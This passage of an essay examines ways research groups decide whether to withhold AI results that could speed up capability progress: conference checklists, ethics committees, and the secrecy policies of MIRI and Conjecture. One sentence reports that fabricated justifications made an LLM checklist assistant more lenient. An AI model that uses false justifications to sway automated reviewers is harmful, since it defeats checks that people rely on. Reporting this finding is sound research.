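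Most teams put in much less effort. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, about 84% of those who had submitted a paper wrote the statement without help from anyone but their co-authors. More than three-quarters believed the conference took no account of the statements, and one respondent said, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it." Yet 43% were confident they had met the requirement. The survey was small and anyone could answer it, so these figures may not represent NeurIPS authors in general. Almost all respondents (92%) said examples would have helped, and an organisation could easily add these to its own form.

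### From statements to checklists

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the 15 questions from the 2024 version. One asks whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects on society, and another asks about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. None mentions faster AI development, and several encourage authors to disclose more. For instance, authors must say whether they have provided all the information needed to reproduce their main results. If the safety group submitted the sample paper, the checklist would prompt the group to include the training settings that a cautious reviewer might want to remove.

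Authors often fill in checklists carelessly. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined 73,922 answers from EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference, and found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work. Authors who answered "no" to a question often had to explain why, and 44.9% of the explanations were poor, usually because they were very short or empty. About 6% of checklists contained contradictory answers.

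Jinnath and Zhao think authors should never dismiss the risks of their work. But many papers at a language conference probably carry very little risk, so 53% is not an error rate. The empty explanations are clearer evidence of carelessness. An organisation reviewing its own papers has an advantage here, because a colleague who reads a one-word answer can ask the author what it means.

### What a second reader adds

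The colleague's job is to catch what the author missed. Suppose authors overlook half of the capability advances in their papers, and colleagues would also overlook half. If the two judge independently, both will miss a quarter of the advances. But a colleague who works on the same team and shares the author's assumptions will tend to overlook the same advances, so the share they both miss could be close to half, almost as much as the author would miss alone.

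An engineer who trains large models would be a better reviewer, because they would quickly see how much a 20% saving matters. But at a company that also builds such models, this engineer might be the first person to use the method that produces the saving.

Reviewers whose main task is something else may also flag very little. In 2020, NeurIPS reviewers could flag any of more than 9,000 submissions for ethical concerns. Only 13 papers, all with strong technical reviews, reached the ethics advisers, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021).

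A colleague who reads only the abstract and main results will miss anything in an appendix. Machine learning researchers often put training settings and side experiments there, so the sample paper's training change would naturally go there too. Reading every appendix would solve this, but the review would no longer be quick.

A language model could do that reading cheaply. Goldberg and colleagues tested a similar idea at NeurIPS 2024 with an assistant that compared authors' checklist answers with the text of their papers. It received 234 submissions. Of the 78 authors who answered a survey afterwards, over 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. Of the 52 authors who described problems, 20 said the assistant was inaccurate, which was the most common complaint. The researchers also found that fabricated justifications could make the assistant more lenient.

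The assistant also read only the first 15,000 words of a long paper, so it could easily have missed an appendix. Current models can read much more, so this limit no longer matters. It is less clear whether a model can distinguish an important capability advance from a trivial one, and the experiment didn't test this.

Even a careful reviewer sees the work late. By the time a draft is ready for review, the researchers have spent months on the project and want credit for it, and they may have given talks about it or sent copies to friends elsewhere. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most NeurIPS authors probably wrote their broader impact statements towards the end of their projects, partly because the conference had announced the requirement late. Apollo Research's rule of reassessing a project at every stage is better suited to unexpected results. Under that rule, the safety group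 could report the training change in the week it measured the saving, before anyone had written a draft.

### What happens to the sample paper?

The outcome depends mainly on where the group reports the 20% saving and how the organisation words its questions. A group that is proud of the saving will mention it in the abstract, where the colleague will see it and flag the paper. The senior reviewer would then probably ask the group to remove the training change and publish the rest.

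A group that regards the saving in computation as a side result may describe it only in an appendix. If asked a general question about risks, an author would probably say there are none, and the colleague would approve the paper with the training change still in it. A direct question about computation would reveal the saving whether it was in the main text or an appendix, provided the author answers honestly.

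The interpretability framing makes reviewers more likely to miss the saving, because reviewers in a hurry judge a paper by its subject. They would flag a paper on cheaper training from its title, but they expect a paper on how models store information to be safety research, especially after reviewing thirty harmless ones. The framing also makes outside engineers less likely to notice the saving, so publishing it in an appendix might do little harm at first. That could change once a paper on efficient training cites it.

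## How does a formal review committee work, and what is its record in AI?

A review committee gives a risky paper more reviewers and more time than a light-touch review does, and researchers can read its procedure in advance. Companies, universities and conferences have set up committees to review AI research. Their record is a poor guide to how they would handle acceleration, because nearly all the known cases concern other harms.

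### A review board for AI developers

In the most detailed proposal, Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2023 that AI developers set up "catastrophic risk review boards". Each board would have at least one member from each of the company's technical safety, security and governance teams. The governance team works on the long-term effects of AI and how to manage them. People on these teams already think about risk as part of their jobs. The board could also consult outsiders when needed.

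Researchers would send the board a paper before publishing it. In one example, five volunteers from the safety teams read the abstract, skim the relevant sections and decide whether the paper needs a review. If it does, they read it in full, consider the short-term and long-term consequences, and write a recommendation to the company's leaders. They can advise publishing the paper, withholding it, or publishing it without certain details, such as how the researchers trained the model. A deadline of perhaps two weeks limits the delay.

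Wasil and colleagues let each company choose whether its board gives advice or makes binding decisions. Leaders can overrule an advisory board when they want to publish, and they often have reason to, since papers attract investors and recruits. Scientists can similarly ignore the recommendations of the US government's biosecurity advisory board. A board with binding powers avoids this problem, but its members would have to block work that their own managers want to release.

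### The questionnaire

Before any major release, researchers would also answer ten questions about its likely effects, and the company's leaders would read the answers. One question is whether the work speeds up the race towards powerful AI. A follow-up is whether the same work, if another group had released it and the company didn't have it, would make AGI easier for the company to build or push the company to move faster.

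That follow-up is the most useful part of the questionnaire here. The sample paper's researchers may not think of a 20% saving as a hazard, but they can easily say whether they would have copied it from a rival.

Researchers also imagine that the release has caused a catastrophe and describe how it might have happened. The suggested threshold for a catastrophe is an incident that kills 1,000 people or costs $1 billion. This exercise works better for misuse risks than for acceleration, because acceleration causes no single incident traceable to a paper.

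The remaining questions cover hype, the benefit to less cautious developers, what would happen if every group released similar work, and whether a limited release would preserve most of the value. Finally, the researchers propose what to release, to whom, when and how, and how to prevent leaks.

Wasil and colleagues took the idea partly from aviation and surgery, where checklists can reduce accidents and fatal complications. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because those checklists often consist of clear, well-defined steps. Nobody can confirm a paper's effect on AGI timelines the way a surgical team can confirm that it has the right patient. They also warn that a completed questionnaire can create a false sense of safety, and that researchers may use it to justify a decision they have already made.

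### What could go wrong

The board would slow publication and take time from safety researchers, who are in short supply. Wasil and colleagues think the deadline and the freedom to skip low-risk papers would limit both problems. They also worry that a member who knows the company's leaders are excited about a paper may not oppose it for fear of retaliation. They suggest that leaders support the board openly and take its advice seriously, but this depends on the goodwill of the people who might retaliate.

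Anonymous reviews could help. A Stanford University panel, described below, keeps its first round of comments anonymous to protect relations between colleagues. Anonymity works less well on a board of three, where an author can probably guess which member objected.

The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, has published a white paper on responsible publication with six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. In related guidance on internal review, it also warns that a slow process creates bottlenecks and encourages researchers to avoid review. It recommends a quick way to identify low-risk work, much like the first reading in the 2023 proposal. Small organisations may lack the resources for an extensive process, and a talented young researcher may prefer an employer that lets staff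 publish everything.

The Partnership on AI also points out that incentives distort review in both directions. Researchers need publications to advance their careers, which favours release, while caution and the wish to keep an advantage over competitors favour secrecy. A board made up entirely of employees isn't well placed to resist these pressures, especially if withholding a paper is both cautious and profitable.

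### DeepMind's committee

DeepMind has had an internal review committee for years. The Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations, according to DeepMind (2022). The Next Web (2023) reported that its members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and specialists in safety, security and policy. They discussed how to spread the benefits of the technology, whether to change areas of research, and which projects needed outside advice.

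DeepMind's committee shows that a large AI developer can regularly review projects as well as finished papers. These descriptions don't reveal how often the committee stopped a paper, or whether it ever considered that a paper might speed up AI development. DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper the same year it described the committee. Either the members didn't treat acceleration as a reason to withhold a paper, or they thought the benefits were greater, or the question never reached them.

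### Stanford's review of research proposals

Much more is known about Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) described its first year in *ESR*. Researchers applying to a large AI funding programme at the university had to write a statement, usually about a page long, on the risks their project posed to society and what they would do about them. The programme chose proposals on merit, passed them to the review panel, and released the money only after the panel had finished.

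At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They rated their concern from one to five and wrote comments. The full panel then met to discuss the most worrying projects and decided which researchers had to respond.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, or 39% of the total. Three of the small projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every project, so the record doesn't show what would happen if it opposed one. At least one member had wanted to veto several. The funding programme had the final say.

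The strongest evidence for having a panel is that in 26 of the 35 small proposals, its members raised an issue the researchers hadn't. Nobody checked whether all of these issues were serious, but the figure suggests that researchers leave a lot out of their statements, even when they know experts will read them.

Researchers mostly liked the process. All 23 who answered a survey were willing to go through it again, though some only if required. Fifty-eight percent thought it had influenced the design of their project, but with so few answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%, according to Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review*. In interviews with 16 researchers from 15 projects, only four could name a specific change they had made, and two of those called it significant. One team was considering reorganising its whole project around privacy. Some people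 had applied to the programme because of the review, so the group may have been unusually sympathetic to it.

One team building models to interpret satellite images said that authoritarian governments already had the resources to collect better data, so its work would add little to their powers of surveillance. The panel pointed out that this was an assumption and suggested gathering evidence on existing surveillance in each area. An infohazard committee could respond in the same way to an author who claims that other labs will soon find the same training method independently.

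The process was less helpful with the hardest part of the job, weighing a project's benefits against its harms. One medical researcher complained that the panel hadn't helped the team decide which were greater. A publication committee has to make that judgment for every paper it reviews, and it can't do so just by asking authors to think harder.

The review continued after its trial year. By late 2024, Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, had required it for research grants for five years, according to the institute's *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024).

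### Ethics reviewers at conferences

Conferences review papers much later, when the authors have finished the work and want it published. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) notes that in 2020 NeurIPS rejected four of the few papers that reached its ethics advisers. The following year, NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted several others on condition that the authors made changes. These are tiny numbers for such a large conference.

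If a conference rejects a paper, the authors can submit it elsewhere. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined submissions to ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and found 2,498 that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. Of these, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found later versions of 446 and compared them with the originals.

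In 217 of the 446 later versions, the authors had changed nothing that related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms. Only 76 (17%) had different methods or procedures, such as new safety evaluations or tighter control over data. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

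These figures may understate or overstate the effect of ethics review. Authors who abandoned a paper because of a flag don't appear in the sample, and some who changed their methods may have had unrelated reasons. The study also measured changes to the research, whereas an infohazard committee mainly wants to change what authors publish. The committee would have succeeded if the safety group had cut the training change from its paper, even if the experiments had stayed the same.

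Conferences lose influence over a paper once they reject it, which is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes they will screen for acceleration. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. That would help with privacy or consent problems, but not much with a training method, because several reviewers at the first conference would already have read it. An employer's committee can act before the paper leaves the organization, and it still has authority over the authors afterwards.

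### Has any committee looked at acceleration?

None of these committees has a published record of judging a paper by whether it would speed up AI development. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the issues in the 35 small Stanford proposals into 14 themes, none of which was faster AI progress. The closest were harms to society, such as job losses, and "dual use", which the panel defined as deliberate misuse. Researchers raised dual use in ten proposals and panel members in eight.

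Conference reviewers seem to have concentrated on other matters too. In the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read closely, the flags concerned harmful applications, discrimination, research practice, or privacy, security and safety. At FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, reviewers and chairs flagged 45 papers, according to FAccT's *Review Process* (2025). The most common reason was that a paper on human subjects didn't mention approval from an ethics committee. Reviewers can check that in a minute, which probably helps explain why they flag it so often.

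The questionnaire from the 2023 proposal addresses acceleration directly, but it is only a recommendation, and no trial of it has been published. The evidence from existing committees therefore supports only the claim that outside readers notice risks that authors miss, at least when those readers know what kind of risk to look for. A committee that wants to catch capability advances would have to name them in its instructions and include someone who can recognise one.

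### What researchers think

Many AI researchers accept the principle of review before publication. In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences. They found that 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat) that research institutions should have a strong norm or policy of holding serious discussions about the ethical implications of publishing. People who knew more about AI safety, or thought it deserved higher priority, were more likely to agree.

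This is only limited support for a committee, because the question was about discussion, and someone could agree with it while opposing any power to stop a paper. The question was also about ethical implications in general rather than acceleration. Only 17% of the people contacted took part, and they answered three years before ChatGPT, when fewer researchers expected their work to have large effects.

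The same survey suggests that researchers would most resent a committee for holding back methods. 84% of respondents said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22% said the same of the trained model. A committee that held back a model would therefore meet little resistance, but for the sample paper it would have to hold back a method, the training change.

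At Stanford, 11 of the interviewed researchers thought the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, but five of them strongly preferred that it try to resolve the problem with the authors first. Others, mainly engineers, were more hesitant. One objected that the panel wouldn't be held responsible if a project it had approved later caused harm, so it was unclear how much authority the panel should have.

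### Can a committee keep up?

Wasil and colleagues thought the review board they proposed could easily handle its workload. OpenAI listed 18 publications in 2022, many of them irrelevant to catastrophic risk. DeepMind published more, but only a small fraction were relevant. They expected a board to fully review between three and ten releases, apparently per year. If three members each spend a day on every full review, ten reviews take 240 hours in total, or two working weeks per member.

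The number of papers has since become much less predictable. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models. If a board spent 15 minutes deciding whether each one needed a review, that would take about 180 hours. If 2% then needed a full review, the 14 reviews would take another 336 hours. The total is about 13 weeks of work for one person. A large company could spare that much staff time once or twice a year, but a small safety group could not.

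Most mathematics has little to do with how to train a model, so a board could probably clear a collection like this quickly, or make one decision about the whole set. Review would take much longer if a model produced machine learning papers at the same rate. At the low end of the 2023 estimate, a sixth of a company's papers would need a full review. For 722 papers, that is about 120 full reviews, which would take one person about a year and a half.

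Demand for review is already growing at conferences. Nishi and colleagues counted 107 flagged submissions at ICLR in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. The increase may come from more submissions or from reviewers flagging papers more readily, but either way there are more flagged papers to read.

Bernstein and colleagues estimated that staff or postdoctoral researchers could save time by clearing about half of Stanford's proposals before the professors saw them. A company could also save time by having a language model do some of the first reading. Neither method would help much with the papers that need judgment, and the number of those papers would also grow.

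A busy committee also needs a rule for papers it hasn't read by the deadline. If it releases them automatically, it will approve more and more papers without examining them. If it holds them back, it will withhold research just because it is overloaded, including safety research that nobody had any reason to withhold. The better rule is probably to release a paper automatically only if the author has stated that the work neither saves computation nor improves performance.

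### Does it help to review projects earlier?

A committee that sees a project plan can influence the work before researchers have spent months on it. Wasil and colleagues encourage researchers to contact the board early, particularly before a large training run. In the Stanford interviews, one researcher said that the panel's comments on data collection might have changed the project, but the team had already collected the data.

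In early review, researchers are applying for money or computing time, so they have a reason to play down the risks. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* makes this point about public funders, whose criteria tend to emphasise benefits and give applicants little reason to mention harms. Stanford asked about harms explicitly, but some researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the panel had to require them to also say what they would do about it.

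Early review works for acceleration concerns when researchers set out to make training cheaper, because the committee can ask at the start who will see the results and whether the group is willing to keep them private. It doesn't work for unexpected findings, such as the training change in the sample paper.

Stanford was arranging to ask researchers for a short update each year, which would eventually reveal an unexpected result. A year is too long in this case because the group might finish the paper within a few months. Apollo Research's rule of reassessing projects at every stage would work better, especially if researchers had to report any saving above a threshold such as 10%.

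### The sample paper before a committee

Suppose the safety group works at a company with a board like the one in the 2023 proposal. The group mentions the 20% saving in its abstract and answers the question about acceleration honestly. The times below are rough assumptions, apart from the two-week deadline.

| Step | Time since submission | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Authors complete the questionnaire | 1 day | 3 |
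| Board reads the abstract and decides on a full review | 3 days | 1 |
| Three members review the paper and write a recommendation | 17 days | 24 |
| Leaders decide | 3 weeks | 2 |
| Authors revise the paper and a member checks it | 4 weeks | 10 |

Reviewing the paper would take about four weeks and 40 hours of work, roughly seven times the work a flagged paper would need in a light-touch review. The board would most likely recommend publishing the account of how the model stores information and leaving out the training change. The safety member can say how useful that account is to other researchers, the governance member can consider how soon another team might find the saving, and the security member can find out who already has the draft.

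A senior reviewer working alone would probably have reached the same decision. The board's main advantage is in checking whether the redaction works. The Partnership on AI describes a scenario in which an organisation misjudges which parts of its research are safe to publish, and a student uses the published parts to reconstruct the rest. If the account of storage makes the training change obvious to an expert, three readers are more likely to notice than one. They might then suggest delaying the whole paper or sending it only to a few safety researchers.

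The company's leaders would have little reason to object to keeping the training change secret, since they could use the saving in their own training runs while competitors went without it. Nobody at an independent safety group would profit from the secret, but the group might have no governance or security team to staff a board. The Partnership on AI has suggested a shared pool of outside experts who sign confidentiality agreements. This would give a small group access to better judgment, but more people would see the training change.

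If the group describes the saving only in an appendix, the board could miss it, just as a light-touch review could, because members might skim the paper and exempt it. To prevent this, the company would need to ask every paper's authors the question about acceleration, even if the paper looks too harmless to review.

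## What happens when an organisation keeps results private by default?

Under a private-by-default rule, a result stays inside the organisation until someone decides to release it. Light-touch reviews and committees usually let a paper go out unless someone objects. The default therefore determines what happens when nobody has time to consider a paper or a committee misses its deadline.

The rule also requires the author to show that publishing would do some good, rather than requiring a colleague who worries about acceleration to show that it would do harm. An author who has already started another project may not bother.

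Apollo Research starts its projects with results private by default, but MIRI and Conjecture explained their rules at greater length, and enough time has passed to see what happened to both.

### MIRI's 2018 policy

In 2017 MIRI began a research programme that involved building software as well as proving theorems. In November 2018 Nate Soares (2018), then its executive director, announced that most results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit to safety.

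MIRI called the aim of its research "deconfusion", which meant being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Part of the new programme looked for a method that would be easier to understand and control than gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks through many small corrections. Soares thought it was very hard to predict whether such work would also make AI more capable. MIRI could safely share the results with everyone if they turned out to be like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of errors by calculating with upper and lower bounds and doesn't make computers any faster. But they might be more like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of methods that can. Because such consequences may take years to appear, Soares wanted to be able to delay release for a very long time.

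He also wanted researchers to think without first asking whether an idea was safe to share. MIRI's staff knew that their insights might help capability research, and many avoided an idea unless they had already worked out where it could lead, which they usually hadn't. MIRI then tried closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room without a tedious process and general agreement. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues and worry about publication later.

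This argument for privacy doesn't depend on the results being dangerous, and Soares wrote that MIRI benefited even when the fears turned out to be silly. But the evidence for it is thin, consisting only of the researchers' own reports. A closed retreat also removes interruptions and the need to impress anyone, which could explain the benefits they reported.

Soares thought outsiders would miss little in the meantime because MIRI's ideas were half-formed. Explaining them also took time away from developing them. He compared the ideas to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into a few equations.

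Soares acknowledged that keeping results private would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, get outside feedback, and show donors that its work deserved support. MIRI would also lose the chance to speed up other people's safety research, and its staff would bear the social and practical burden of keeping secrets. MIRI planned to work on the recruitment problem, and the loss to other researchers didn't much worry Soares. He expected MIRI to bear the remaining drawbacks in full. It could accept them in 2018 because money was less tight than before and it no longer regarded outreach as its strength. Overall, he predicted "a significant net speed-up" in MIRI's research.

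### How people reacted

Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* that MIRI was the first organisation to stop openly publishing all of its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step seemed useful, if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences.

Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, linked to the announcement on LessWrong, where the response was mostly sympathetic. Ben Pace thought the policy was sensible for a group that cared only about research progress, since original work often needs isolation, but a very bad strategy for outreach and for building a field. David Manheim recognised the problem of mental walls from biosecurity, where specialists avoid discussing some defences in public because doing so could give bad actors ideas.

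Other readers thought about people outside MIRI who hoped to do similar work. Donald Hobson pointed out that someone who might join in five years was probably already reading MIRI's papers to learn how to think about the subject. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it understood an area well enough to be confident the notes were safe to share. Another reader was planning a dissertation on ways to limit what an AI system does, and feared he would spend it rediscovering insights MIRI already had. He still thought the policy might be worthwhile.

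### What became of the research

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans while supporting the programme on a smaller scale. In 2023 it changed direction, and in 2024 it explained that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its main objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One senior staff member disagreed, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run.

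The programme had stalled two years after Soares forecast a significant speed-up, which counts against his prediction. But that doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure. Soares had described the work as "blue sky" research from the start, and MIRI's leaders later judged that the whole field, including the groups that published freely, had made far too little progress. Nobody knows how the same researchers would have done with more visitors, critics and distractions.

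The outcome is even weaker evidence about whether the policy prevented any acceleration. A project can fail at its main aim and still produce a useful trick for training models, and outsiders would need to see the unpublished results to judge whether this one did. MIRI probably had little of that sort to hide, because it wasn't trying to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency. MIRI said publicly that the research had disappointed its leaders, but outsiders can't compare what it found with what it withheld, so the experiment generated very little of the data Clark had hoped for.

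MIRI's change of direction also meant that the condition under which Pace had found the policy sensible no longer held. An organisation that spends most of its effort persuading governments and the public needs people to see its reasoning.

### Conjecture's 2022 policy

Conjecture published a much more detailed set of rules in July 2022, a few months after its founding. It expected some of its safety research to produce ways of making AI more capable, and it wanted to stop them spreading.

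Conjecture's three levels of disclosure (secret, private and public) resemble Apollo Research's, except that staff can discuss a private project only with named groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation. An access document lists who knows about each secret or private project and which details they may mention more widely. One person, the infohazard coordinator, has access to everything. Conjecture gave this job to its chief executive, Connor Leahy, and named three colleagues to succeed him, in order.

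Within the company, staff share a secret only with people who need to know it, because each additional person could leak it. Ideally, nobody else even knows how many secret projects exist. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is only 21% (0.95^30). It is 74% if each employee is 99% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable. At 95% reliability, a secret known to five people has a 77% chance of staying secret. These figures assume that each person's lapse is independent, which isn't quite right, but small groups clearly leak less.

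Staff should also practise what Conjecture calls "meta-honesty". If someone asks directly, they admit that they are following a policy of hiding certain things and explain why. This fits awkwardly with the document's advice that staff usually avoid implying that infohazards exist and talk about their other work instead. Outsiders will therefore be told that something is being hidden only if they ask directly.

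Conjecture presumes five kinds of information to be hazardous:

- code that trains neural networks faster
- a new technique that does so
- a specific new theory that leads to such techniques
- the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique to train networks faster
- the fact that Conjecture is interested in using one

The last two are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense, because the technique is already public and others would learn from Conjecture's interest that it is worth trying.

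The burden of proof falls much more heavily on people who want to share a project than on people who want to keep it secret. Anyone can ask to make a new project secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Any project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as a secret. To make a secret project private, every member and the coordinator must agree. To make a private project public, every member must agree and the team must persuade a strong majority of trusted outside researchers. The company considered asking Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others.

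Requiring every team member to agree before publication prevents the unilateralist's curse within the team, since the member most keen to publish can't act alone. But it also lets the most cautious member block everyone else. If each of five members would independently approve a harmless paper 90% of the time, all five would approve it only 59% of the time.

### Does the policy help anyone recognise a hazard?

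One reader complained that Conjecture had published a process rather than a guide. Apart from the list of five, the text gives little help in deciding whether an idea is hazardous and why, so the project leader and the coordinator have to judge.

The complaint seems fair, although it matters more for some results than others. The training change in the sample paper is plainly a new technique that trains networks faster, so no further guidance is needed to classify it. The original work on induction heads is harder to classify, because it was only later used to design more efficient models. A cautious reader would keep it secret because it could "conceivably" lead to capability progress, but the same is true of most interpretability research.

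In 2022, Conjecture promised to write better guidelines for choosing a level after some months of experience. The version of the policy on its website in 2025 omits the promise and has no such guidelines. It also replaces the names of the coordinator's successors with job titles in one passage but keeps the old names in another, so the company doesn't seem to have maintained the text very closely.

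The policy was still on the website in August 2026, but it probably governs very little now. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from AI. The published rules don't cover the company's closure, so it is unclear who can now release a secret project. Conjecture asked its staff to sign non-disclosure agreements, which may still bind them.

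### Why an open community finds secrecy hard

Leahy had earlier helped found EleutherAI, the volunteer collective that set out to reproduce GPT-3, and he cited his experience there as a reason for Conjecture's policy. EleutherAI's members weighed the benefits and risks of each release, and Leahy said the group wouldn't have published a model larger or better than any existing one. He thought it had done remarkably well at keeping some of its discoveries private, but that there were obvious limits to containing information in such an open place.

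Open groups have difficulty withholding hazardous ideas largely because volunteers in a public chat channel share ideas as they have them, so strangers have read an idea before anyone can decide whether it is hazardous. A company can delay that decision because it controls who sees its internal discussions. Leahy said a good policy should make sharing intentional, rather than as hard as possible. EleutherAI continued to work in the open after he founded Conjecture. Conjecture's policy treats anything its staff post in EleutherAI's public channels as public, as it does posts on internet forums.

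### What secrecy costs the people who practise it

The fullest criticism comes from Beren (2023), who had worked under such rules. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* describes what he had seen in AI safety organisations and social circles. He had worked at Conjecture, though he doesn't name it in the essay.

His main complaint is that secrecy cuts people off from feedback. Researchers often told him they had an idea that might substantially advance capabilities. When he finally heard the idea, it had sometimes been in the machine learning literature for years, with very mixed results. They hadn't searched the literature properly, since there seemed little point in checking an idea they didn't intend to use. They also hadn't tested it, because tests are tedious and other safety researchers may look down on capability work. So they never found out that the idea was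 old or didn't work, and they kept thinking that dangerous ideas are easy to come up with.

Beren would call something an infohazard only if there were strong evidence that it advances capabilities by more than a typical NeurIPS paper, works on real systems at scale, isn't already reasonably well known in the field, and has no implications for safety. He agreed that people should generally keep quiet about a method that made training 100 times faster.

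The requirement that an idea work at scale is probably too strict. One critic argued that an important part of a future system may do nothing impressive until the other parts exist, just as rocket fuel wouldn't improve an aeroplane. He also thought a safety researcher could lose little by staying silent. If others are likely to publish the same idea eventually, the researcher can work on something else until they do, and loses even less if the idea turns out to be wrong. That works for a side idea, but not for a project someone has spent a year on.

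A commenter on *The problem with infohazards as a concept* disputed Beren's picture of science as many people making small contributions, and argued that a few outlying ideas have most of the impact. This fits the evidence that the transformer accounted for most of the measured gains in efficiency. The argument supports guarding a few results closely, but to tell those results apart from the many that only sound important, an organisation still needs the feedback Beren wants.

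Secrecy also affects how colleagues treat each other. Beren found that access to secrets became a mark of status, and that people could claim to have a dangerous idea without risk because nobody could check it. Leaders could avoid questions by saying that their reasons were too hazardous to share. Conjecture had anticipated the problem of status, and wrote that access to a secret was no sign of it and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one didn't. It also hoped that written rules would spare people the awkwardness of asking for secrecy each time. Beren's is one person's account, but it describes how people behaved, whereas Conjecture described how it wanted them to behave.

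Conjecture also acknowledged that secrecy was emotionally hard on its staff. Most were young immigrants who socialised mainly with their colleagues and mostly talked with them about their projects. Conjecture considered giving people on secret projects some open work as well, or a confidant who knew the project only in outline. It was concerned partly because lonely or stressed employees are more likely to leak information.

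Work can be duplicated inside the organisation as well as outside it, because two teams that follow the need-to-know rule could unknowingly study the same thing. Conjecture relied on the coordinator to notice any overlap, which is a lot for one person to track. In the discussion of MIRI's policy, John Maxwell suggested that some duplication might be useful. Independent teams are unlikely to overlook the same flaw, and NASA has had three teams write the same software for that reason. But NASA compares the three versions, which safety groups can't do if each keeps its work private.

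The losses in hiring and funding are harder to measure, because people who decided not to apply or donate leave no record. They probably hurt small nonprofits most, since a company with products to sell can attract staff and investors without publishing its methods. MIRI announced its secrecy and appealed for software engineers in the same post, asking them to join a programme whose technical details they couldn't read.

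### The sample paper under this rule

Suppose the safety group works under rules like Conjecture's and notices the 20% saving halfway through its project. The training change is on the list of presumed hazards, so the group makes it a secret project, separate from the study of how the model stores information. The access document names the four authors, the coordinator and anyone else who heard about the saving at a team meeting.

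The training change then stays secret without any further decision. Nobody has to estimate its effect on timelines or persuade the organisation's leaders, and the paper doesn't go out automatically after a deadline. This makes the rule better than either kind of review at keeping the change secret.

The rule does worse with the account of storage, which has most of the paper's value for safety but also stays private until someone argues for releasing it. If the authors do, all of them and most of the outside readers must agree. Those readers can't check whether the redacted paper gives away the training change unless they know what the change is. Telling three of them raises the number of people who know from five to eight. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them keep it falls from 77% to 66%. The group could ask the readers to judge only the redacted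 version, but they would then be less likely to notice that an expert could reconstruct the rest.

If the authors regard the saving as a side result, the rule keeps it private only until they propose releasing the whole paper because of its findings on storage. Whoever reviews the paper then could miss the saving in an appendix, just as other reviewers could.

The training change may also not produce the same saving on large models, and a safety group may have neither the computers nor the inclination to find out. If the group published the method, another team would probably test it and report if it failed. Under this rule, the group could keep a method that doesn't work secret for years, and delay the paper on storage to protect it, because nobody has tested it.

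## What happened when physicists, biologists and cryptographers tried to withhold results?

A private-by-default rule binds only the organisation that adopts it, so another group can publish the same result a week later. Nuclear physicists, flu researchers and cryptographers have each tried to get their whole field to withhold results. The physicists failed in 1939 but succeeded in 1940, when many of the same people were involved.

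### Szilard's campaign, 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard started worrying about nuclear secrecy years before his colleagues. In 1933 he realised that if a particle could make an atom emit two more particles, a chain reaction might follow and release enormous energy. By 1935, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which draws on the physicists' own papers, he was proposing that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. They also thought secrecy was alien to science, and suspected that he had patented his ideas to make money.

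In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission. A chain reaction now seemed possible if each fission released enough new neutrons. Szilard, who had moved to New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He considered a chain reaction unlikely and thought it was cautious to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was more cautious to assume a chain reaction would happen.

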